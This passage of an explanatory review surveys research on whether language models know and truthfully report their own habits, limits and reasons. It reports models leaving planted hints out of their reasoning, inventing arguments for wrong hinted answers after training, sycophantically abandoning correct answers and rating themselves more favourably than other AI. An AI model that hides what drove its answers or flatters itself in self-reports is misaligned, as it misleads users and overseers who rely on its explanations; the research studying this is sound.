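This suggests that a lead can appear without special training, but it does not answer Song and colleagues, because the comparison is with an average of other models rather than a near twin. A model could guess well from its own clues just because the copy giving the clues and the copy guessing make the same word associations.

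The researchers measured how often GPT-5.2 chose each option in the dilemmas, both after reasoning and when it had to answer at once. They also asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. The most striking result was that these predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. *Me, Myself, and π* concludes that models have hidden access to their longer-term behaviour. But its analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a more modest explanation. Asking for a prediction spread the network's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and the paper conjectures that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, telling the model to consider the dilemma carefully might have worked as well as asking what it would choose.

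*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. That seems right for short answers to a single prompt. A habit is harder for a model to describe because it extends over many prompts.

### Habits that a model learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have new habits and then asked the models to describe them. The training examples showed the behaviour but never described it. The three habits were preferring a risky gamble to a smaller but certain reward, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word without the model saying it first. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain these habits and repeat the tests on open models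 in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" When Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment, 100% of the replies about risk and 85% of those about code showed awareness of the habit. For the word game, 66% of replies did so with one target word and 56% with another. The fine-tuning of these models was very small and changed only one layer of the network.

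This is good evidence that a model can describe a habit that nobody has described to it. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on associations in their original training text, where people who post insecure code may also say that it is insecure. This could explain some of the results, but not an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models accurately reported randomly generated decision weights.

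Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the models described themselves in much the same way when the fine-tune was replaced with a single fixed pattern added to the activations. The pattern for risk had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, and using the wrong pattern produced a self-aware reply only 10–22% of the time. The models may therefore have no general faculty for observing their habits. The risk pattern could make a model both choose the gamble and say "risk" when someone asks about its preferences.

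*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging self-reports by whether they share their computation with the decisions they describe. By that standard, it might count in a report's favour if the same pattern drives both the habit and the description, and a user could reasonably rely on the report as long as that remains true. But experimenters had just put these strong, narrow habits in place, whereas an assistant's tendency to agree with users, or to summarise long documents, arises from training on many things at once.

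### Habits that nobody planted

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested ordinary habits like these with nine evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the sycophancy evaluation, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons it. The rate varies by academic subject, so a model with accurate knowledge of this habit should be able to identify the subjects in which it gives way most often.

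They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The table shows how well different predictions of a model's behaviour correlated with what it did, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | .19 |
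| A different model, given the same record | .28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | .35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

More information improved predictions of the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. The rate at which other models gave way was a better predictor of its behaviour than its own estimates.

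The models did have individual habits to report, since on some of the evaluations nearly all the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. Models' predictions of their own behaviour, when based on the exact questions, added a little information about sycophancy that other models' behaviour did not supply, so the models may have a little self-knowledge. But the leading models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller models did, although the margin of error could hide a small improvement.

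The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviours at about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant is likely to give in to pressure would do better to ask it how AI assistants behave.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile their results with those of Binder and colleagues. The network may compute its answer to a single prompt, or the beginning of it, while processing that prompt, so training can connect that computation to a report. No single run of the network computes how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations, so training has no similar computation to connect to a report of that rate.

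If the assistant says "I tend to agree with users too readily", the statement is probably true of AI assistants in general and may be true of this one. But it draws on a general theory, as did the accounts that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave of their intelligence ratings, so it gives little information about how this assistant differs from others or why it gave in to the user on this occasion.

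A record of the model's past behaviour would help, as McCarthy's journal was meant to, but in this study another model made better use of the same record. Testing the model on similar questions was difficult. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models on newly generated scenarios that resembled the tests, the results correlated only .14 with behaviour on the real ones. A few invented questions about other contracts might therefore mislead an assistant about how it treats this one.

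### Confidence that matches results

Claims about missing knowledge are easier to check, because researchers can ask a model how likely it is to be right and then mark its answers. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the results, so that the model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives itself a 90% chance of being right on each of five questions and gets four right. It gives itself a 60% chance on each of the other five and gets two right. The model is overconfident, because it is right 80% of the time when it claims 90%, and 40% of the time when it claims 60%. Its confidence still helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is right more often when it is more confident.

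To measure this, take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are equal in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting a tie as half gives

(12 + 10/2) / 24 ≈ 0.71

Researchers call this figure the AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that gave itself a 60% chance on all ten questions would be perfectly calibrated, since it got six right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its user could not tell which answers to check. The overconfident model is more useful to her. If she knows its history, she can read "90%" as 80% and "60%" as 40%, which corrects the calibration without changing the ranking.

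### Whether models know what they can do

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All of the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next.

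In another experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks that a model had an even chance of solving. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to be more cautious. It came to accept only about half of the tasks, and its profits rose, but it got no better at recognising which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many tasks as before.

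Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of success after each step of long software tasks, and found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Several Sonnet models were much better at telling successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished answer. That is encouraging for self-diagnosis, which also comes after the answer. Models that used written reasoning did no better than the others.

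A harder test had similar results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chances for each one, then spent about three weeks trying to solve them. The researchers left out 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was defective.

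| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, with computer-checked proofs. This is impressive, but its own estimates implied that it would solve about 54. Its AUROC was 0.71, the same as in the small example, so its confidence was a reasonable guide to which conjectures to try first. High confidence often reflected a real feature of the problem that the model could exploit, but the model also repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification for most of a proof.

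The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model chose conjectures it thought it could solve, so the list favors problems on which it overestimated its chances. The AUROC is also based on only nine successes, some of which used related arguments. To find out how well the model knows its limits in general, Khaitan and colleagues would need to test it on problems chosen by someone else, including ones it expected to fail.

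### Knowing that a question is hard

A model could rank problems well without knowing anything about itself, because problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of academic ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions of their own success across subjects had a correlation of .43 with their actual success, but the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of .62 with it. The average has an advantage because it removes some of the noise in individual predictions, but these results show no sign that models have privileged access to their own abilities.

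This matters less for the limits of a model's knowledge than for its habits. If the assistant warns the woman that her question belongs to a difficult area of law and that its answer may be wrong, the warning is useful even if every other assistant would have given it. But she would not be warned about gaps peculiar to this assistant, such as not knowing about a statute that appeared after its training.

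Models do seem to have internal signals that such a warning could draw on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes activation patterns that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Researchers made the model invent facts more often or less often by altering these patterns, so the patterns affect whether a model attempts an answer as well as reflecting what it can recall.

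Such a signal can still be wrong about a particular fact. Singh and colleagues note that people have a similar problem, since their sense of whether they have memorised something can come from mere familiarity. If a model's signal works in the same way, the name of a well-known statute might trigger it even if the model had never learned the statute's rules on notice periods. The assistant would then answer confidently and, when the woman complained, would have little reason to suspect that missing knowledge had caused the poor answer.

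## Whether a model's explanation of an answer is true

People more often ask a model to explain a single answer than to describe its habits or the limits of its knowledge. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, and *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper, describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

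An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the contract that she must give thirty days' notice because of clause 12. If it took the number from clause 12 but misread it, the explanation is faithful, and she can find the mistake by reading the clause. When Claude added 36 and 59, its answer was right, but its explanation included a step it had not performed.

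A wrong answer with a plausible but unfaithful explanation is probably the worst combination. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which may make errors harder to notice. Expertise only partly protects a reader. A doctor may spot bad medicine in an explanation that impresses a patient with its vocabulary, but even a medically sound explanation may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

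### Reasons given before the answer and after it

Written reasoning comes before the answer, so the model can use it to produce the answer. An explanation that the user requests afterwards cannot have affected the answer, so it is faithful only if it correctly reports how the model produced that answer.

Written reasoning therefore has a better chance of being faithful, but it can still mislead. The model might have given the same answer without it, in which case the steps don't explain the answer. Or the steps may have affected the answer along with something the model didn't write down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recommends thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as a story about how the model reasoned. Someone doing long division on paper writes down the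 digits she needs to remember, but not why she trusted the figures she started with. METR considers faithfulness in every situation a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not need.

A model's written reasoning is informative only while the model needs it to solve the problem. If the model can solve the problem without writing anything down, the reasoning it does write may contain little for a reader to check.

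### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers usually can't check a model's explanation against the real cause of its answer, because they don't know the cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues got around this by supplying a cause themselves. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the right option was always A. The cues changed the models' answers, and the models' written reasoning justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

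*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on two models that produce long written reasoning. The researchers asked each model a question, then asked it again with a hint. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that contained an answer. Others were meant to be more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

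Averaged over the different hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For the group that included the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in most of the test settings. They often made up a case for the wrong answer instead. In an example from Anthropic, the model has to choose which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning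 the hint.

This resembles the case of the shoppers who praised the stockings on the right, except that the shoppers had no idea position could matter, while the model had the hint in its prompt and could have quoted it. The model may not have known that it would have answered differently without the hint. As with concept injection, only the researchers had a comparison run, in this case one without the hint.

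Anthropic acknowledges that the setting was artificial and that its questions did not require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may need to write down what it is relying on before it can reach its answer.

### Hint tests on models of 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong option. Models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times in response to the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

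Young also measured the same cases a second way, by first searching the reasoning for telltale phrases and then sending only the remaining cases to a panel of three judges.

| Source of the hint | Openly relied on it, according to one judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
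| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted the reasoning as faithful if it contained something like "the professor believes", whereas the judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. So the models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time but presented the opinion as a reason for their answer only about half the time. A mention can alert a reader to a possible influence, but the explanation still gives the wrong cause if it credits the answer to something else.

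The rise from 25% to 70% is not evidence of progress. DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test. Comparing models within Young's study is more informative, since they all faced the same questions and hints.

The leading closed models of 2026 still follow some wrong hints too, though recent Claude models follow them less often than older ones did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention the hints. These rates are hard to compare with earlier rates because companies now tend to release only a summary of the written reasoning.

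A user who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than one who also reads the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their written reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. But they may simply have left it out because the prompt asked them to select an option and did not ask what had influenced them.

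Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on how well the hint fits its own reasoning. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions a wrong hint because it conflicts with the steps the model has already written. This pattern would help anyone investigating poor answers, although models also failed to acknowledge many of Young's wrong hints.

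### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint tests count every omission as a falsehood. A network combines many influences in parallel, so any explanation in words has to compress them and leave some out. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but the factors it does name may have influenced the answer.

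They tested this on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the written reasoning was unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases for the smallest Llama model and usually in fewer than 20% for the other two. So some of the reasoning that omitted the hint did help produce the answer, though most cases showed no sign of this in this test.

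Zaman and Srivastava also generated many replies to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. For the Gemma model with the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. They take this as evidence that the omissions reflect limited space rather than unfaithfulness.

This seems too generous. If each reply mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k replies does so is

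1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reply independently has probability p = 0.13 of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k = 16 replies mentions it is about 0.89. A model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time would therefore do just as well on this measure, even though most users read only one reply. With the metadata hint, and with a hint that marked the suggested option with black squares, even sampling 16 replies barely helped.

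Their most useful finding is that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments for option A, and then to choose A because of those arguments. A reader would see real steps towards the answer, but not the opinion that prompted them.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hint tests check only whether an explanation leaves out a hint that the researchers planted. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked instead how much an explanation gets right. If an explanation names the model's real criteria, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer when the details of the question change.

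In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasised her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. The researchers then changed the question so that she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. A reader who trusted the explanations would expect GPT-5.2 to change its answer and Sonnet to give the same one again, and both did.

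The readers in this experiment were five other language models, called predictors. Each predictor saw the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicted the new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement, so a gain of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.00% of the time without explanations and 81.38% with them. The gain is 7.38 / 26.00, so the explanations reduced errors by about 28.4%.

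Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. All the models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Very small models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

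This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide, but weaker evidence that the information comes from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the drop in the other families was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The difference was consistent, and they see it as a sign of privileged access. But an outsider's explanation provided most of the benefit, much as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment could account for the intelligence ratings. An explanation from a near twin, of the kind that Song, Mahowald and Hu used, might have provided the rest.

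Part of the gain also depends on which model is predicting the answers. Without an explanation, the predictors expected too many changes. One of them, Qwen3-32B, predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and this fell to 20.4% when it could read the explanation. The explanations raised its overall accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, but they raised the accuracy of the best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, by only 4.8.

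A model's stated confidence gave some indication of which explanations to trust. When Claude Opus 4.5 expressed high confidence in its answers, its explanations improved the predictions by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 when it expressed medium confidence. Across all the models, however, high confidence did not indicate that the answer itself was right.

### An explanation that misled every reader

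For 6.4% of the altered questions put to Claude Opus 4.5, all five predictors read its explanation and still mispredicted its answer. In one case, a self-driving car had lost its brakes. It could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. Claude chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that the principle of not actively causing harm should take precedence.

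The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Claude should have continued again under its stated principle, but it chose to swerve. Its choice killed the men in both versions, and its explanation had not mentioned sex. GPT-5.2 did the same and gave a similar explanation.

Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have affected the answers. Still, a reader could not have told from the explanation that swapping the sexes could reverse the choice. If Claude had been indifferent between the two options, it would have needed to call the choice arbitrary to explain it faithfully.

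Explanations of answers to moral dilemmas were the least informative overall, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. For the Gemma 3 models the gain on the dilemmas was negative, so readers would have done better to ignore the explanations. The evidence that models conceal socially awkward motives is mixed. On the income questions, changes to race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to go with misleading explanations. Changes to education and occupation were more likely to do so, perhaps because models cannot easily describe how they weigh these factors.

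### How an explanation can help and still omit the cause

The hint experiments and the prediction test examine different parts of an explanation, so their results only seem to disagree. The prediction test changes ordinary details of the question, such as a patient's age or an employee's salary, and scores an explanation on how many of those details' effects it gets right. None of its questions contained a planted hint, so it could not have detected an explanation that left one out. A hint test changes only the hint, and its score does not count whatever else the explanation gets right. A model could therefore explain correctly how it weighs symptoms, and help a reader predict most of its diagnoses, while failing to mention that a hint about a professor's opinion decided one of them.

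Suppose the assistant tells the woman that it gave her an overview because her contract was long. She might find that it does tend to summarise long documents and answer directly about short ones, so she has learned something true from the explanation. But if the decisive factor was the developer's instruction to avoid legal advice, cutting the contract to one page will only get her a shorter overview. The explanation is incomplete in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, and it has led her to try the wrong remedy.

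The prompt also matters. Mayne and colleagues asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the reply helped the predictors more than the written reasoning did, although the reasoning was over five times as long on average. Young asked for an option, and the models Young tested disclosed hints mainly in their reasoning. A reader may do best to ask explicitly for the important factors and check the written reasoning for anything the list omits.

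### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the usual ways of measuring faithfulness do not suit explanations that a model writes about itself. Most of them test how altering the input affects the answer. For example, if a model says it judged a film review positive because of the word "delightful", researchers can delete that word and check whether the judgement changes.

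Such tests rest on three assumptions, which the paper takes from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg: two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, and the different parts of an input contribute independently. All three are doubtful for language models. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even a missing comma can change an answer, so a changed answer need not mean that the deleted word was important. A model may still call a review positive after researchers delete every positive word, because it can rely on its training instead of the text. Altered text can also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or responds to the oddity.

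These are serious problems for a test that runs each prompt once. Testers can reduce the first two by repeating each run and measuring how often an irrelevant change, such as an added sentence about the weather, also alters the answer. The third seems less serious. If the model would have called the review positive without the word "delightful", its explanation was probably wrong, and the paper acknowledges that such a result can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. Mayne and colleagues avoid some of the unnatural text by taking most of their altered questions from real records. *From Plausible to Actionable* leaves out prediction tests on the grounds that they derive from faithfulness and plausibility, so its criticisms do not settle how good those tests are.

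The paper proposes that researchers also judge explanations by their *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. For example, a model might translate a technical analysis into language a layperson can use, or set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models might also contribute different points of view to a group's discussion. Researchers could measure the benefit by comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations.

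Faithfulness hardly matters in the doctor's case, because she can check the evidence against the patient's notes, and a good argument is useful to her even if it played no part in the model's choice. Sarkar sees the same use for exoplanations.

When someone asks why this assistant gave this answer, however, the explanation is a claim about the model's own processing, and the user has no patient's notes to check it against. The paper accepts this, at least in principle, since it presents actionability as a complement to faithfulness and states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." An experiment of the kind it proposes could still be useful here if it recorded whether people's actions solved the problem, and not only whether the explanation helped them decide what to do.

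## Finding the cause of an unhelpful response

Diagnosing a poor answer requires naming what made it worse, not just what produced it. To reach a diagnosis unaided and use it, a program has to notice that its answer failed, locate the step that went wrong, name the cause, check it, and repair the answer. The designers of the symbolic programs that assigned blame by consulting a trace had prepared them for most of these steps. A language model has no list of possible faults, and getting one step right doesn't guarantee the next. For example, the assistant with the contract could notice that it had ignored the clause but still blame a file that had arrived intact. It could also do better on a second attempt without anyone learning what went wrong in the first.

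### Noticing and locating a mistake

Models are less reliable when they have to notice a mistake themselves than when a user points it out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, asked GPT-4o to find mistakes in 214 of its own failed attempts at maths problems and propose corrections. It proposed corrections for only 141, and Ma and colleagues note that models sometimes wrongly conclude that there was no mistake. Stronger models may not be better at correcting themselves. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. Li's explanation is that the errors stronger models still make are deeper.

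Assistants sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it, so an assistant may also accept an unjustified complaint and diagnose a failure that never happened.

Most research on locating errors concerns *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser and sometimes sharing the task with other agents. A run can contain hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that the error that eventually made the run fail may have come from a single early decision. Researchers call the search for that step *failure attribution*.

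Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step responsible. On short runs (9 steps on average), the best of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the right step 52% of the time. On long runs (29 steps on average), the best result was 39%. The models were better at identifying which agent had made the mistake. Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long runs but found the step in only 36%. The percentages imply a test set of 28 long runs, so small differences between models mean little.

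These figures partly reflect a badly posed question. A step counts as decisive if correcting the agent's action there would have made the run succeed, but the labellers had to judge this by reading. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the long runs and found the label doubtful in 14. In some of these, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

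Zheng and colleagues also used the activations of seven small open models to look for the faulty step. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores each step from the model's activations at the end of that step, and took the step with the highest score. For the largest Qwen model on short runs, the probe was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model. They then found the parts of the network that attended most to the faulty step and fed their selection into the parts that produce the answer. This raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30%.

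They conclude that the models know more than they say, but "know" may be too strong, because the probe learned from labelled failures and could have picked up regularities such as where in a run mistakes usually occur. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary hidden states only weakly distinguish the original mistake from other steps, and they trained another network to bring out the difference. Both studies needed a probe or network trained outside the model to read the information. The models were also reading transcripts of other systems' work, so the results don't show whether stored activations would help a model find its own mistakes.

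Naming the type of mistake is hard too. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a system that breaks the analysis of a failed run into parts instead of judging the whole transcript at once. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, this raised the share of correctly located steps from 2–4% to 28–31%, and the share of correctly classified failures from 18–21% to only 42–46%.

### Questions with two steps

If a question takes only two steps to answer, researchers can compare a model's explanation of a wrong answer with signs of what happened inside the network. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) used questions such as "Which country did the director of the film *Persona* come from?" A model would normally identify the director as Ingmar Bergman, then his country as Sweden.

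After each answer, Bhan and colleagues asked the model for a simple explanation, and a second model picked out the middle step named in that explanation. They also copied the first model's activations at the end of the film's title into a new prompt with the question "What is the following?", and the model's reply put those activations into words. They counted an explanation as faithful if the person it named appeared in any of these replies. The table breaks down the wrong answers for two of the models.

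| Middle step in the explanation | What the internal readings contained | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same person | 43.1% | 24.2% |
| Wrong | The same wrong person | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| Right | No sign of that person | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Wrong | The right person, but not the one named | 4.4% | 13.7% |
| Wrong | Neither person | 22.8% | 46.5% |

Suppose a model answers "Norway" and explains that Bergman directed *Persona* and was Norwegian. If the readings contain Bergman, the model seems to have got the first step right and the second wrong. It offers the explanation to defend its answer, but a reader who knows that Bergman was Swedish can use it to find the error. About 60% of Gemma's explanations of wrong answers were faithful, compared with about 33% of Mistral's. These figures include explanations that matched a failed first step.

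An explanation can also hide the faulty step. In 12.5% of Gemma's wrong answers, its explanation named the right person but the readings showed no sign of them. A reader would then look for the error in the second step, although the model may never have completed the first. But the readings are not reliable enough to show whether it did. Even when Gemma answered correctly, the right person appeared in them only 65% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have skipped the first step, or the method may have missed it.

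Bhan and colleagues therefore added a test that involved asking the question again. They began the new prompt with the solution to the first step, for example that Bergman directed *Persona*. This hint should help most when the first step had failed, which is what an explanation with the wrong middle step suggests. They calculated

R = (accuracy with the hint, if the explanation had the wrong middle step) / (accuracy with the hint, if it had the right one)

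score = log(R for faithful explanations / R for unfaithful explanations)

A positive score means that faithful explanations were the better guide to which step had failed. The scores for three Gemma models were 0.48, 0.14 and 0.22. A similar test with hints about the second step also gave positive scores, but on a subset of 352 questions two of the three scores were negative. The second hint also contained the final answer, so a model could have copied that answer without repairing anything. The results modestly support the idea that a faithful explanation helps locate a fault.

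### Misreading and choosing badly

Even after someone finds the faulty step, its cause may be unclear. An agent that takes the wrong action may have misread its situation, or read it correctly and chosen badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, distinguished these cases by asking the agent factual questions about the same situation, such as whether its last action had succeeded and what it was carrying. They asked each question separately so that no answer could influence another. Most of the 18 systems they tested were fast models that choose an action from a list and write no reasoning to inspect.

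For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A user could run the same kind of test on the contract by asking the assistant only what clause 12 requires. If it answers correctly, the assistant received the clause and can read it, so something else must have caused it to give an overview.

This inference holds only if the facts determine the right action. Li and colleagues check this by grouping all situations with the same answers to the factual questions. If no single action is right in every situation in a group, a model could answer every factual question correctly and still have no way to choose the right action. Among generated situations that passed the check, some models read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but did much worse when they had to do both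 at once. A short program that combined these models' own factual answers chose the right action 96–100% of the time, so their failure lay in putting the facts together.

### Six models explain a misjudgment

Lee tested how models explain an error after someone has pointed it out. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes and to state their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model the correct matches and asked what had led to its choices.

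The explanations almost never attributed the fault to anything but the model itself. A search found phrases that faulted the texts or the setup in only 4 of the 603 explanations. The models differed much more in how often their explanations mentioned stereotypes.

| Model | Correct matches, no background given | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
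| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33%. DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most fluently and began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

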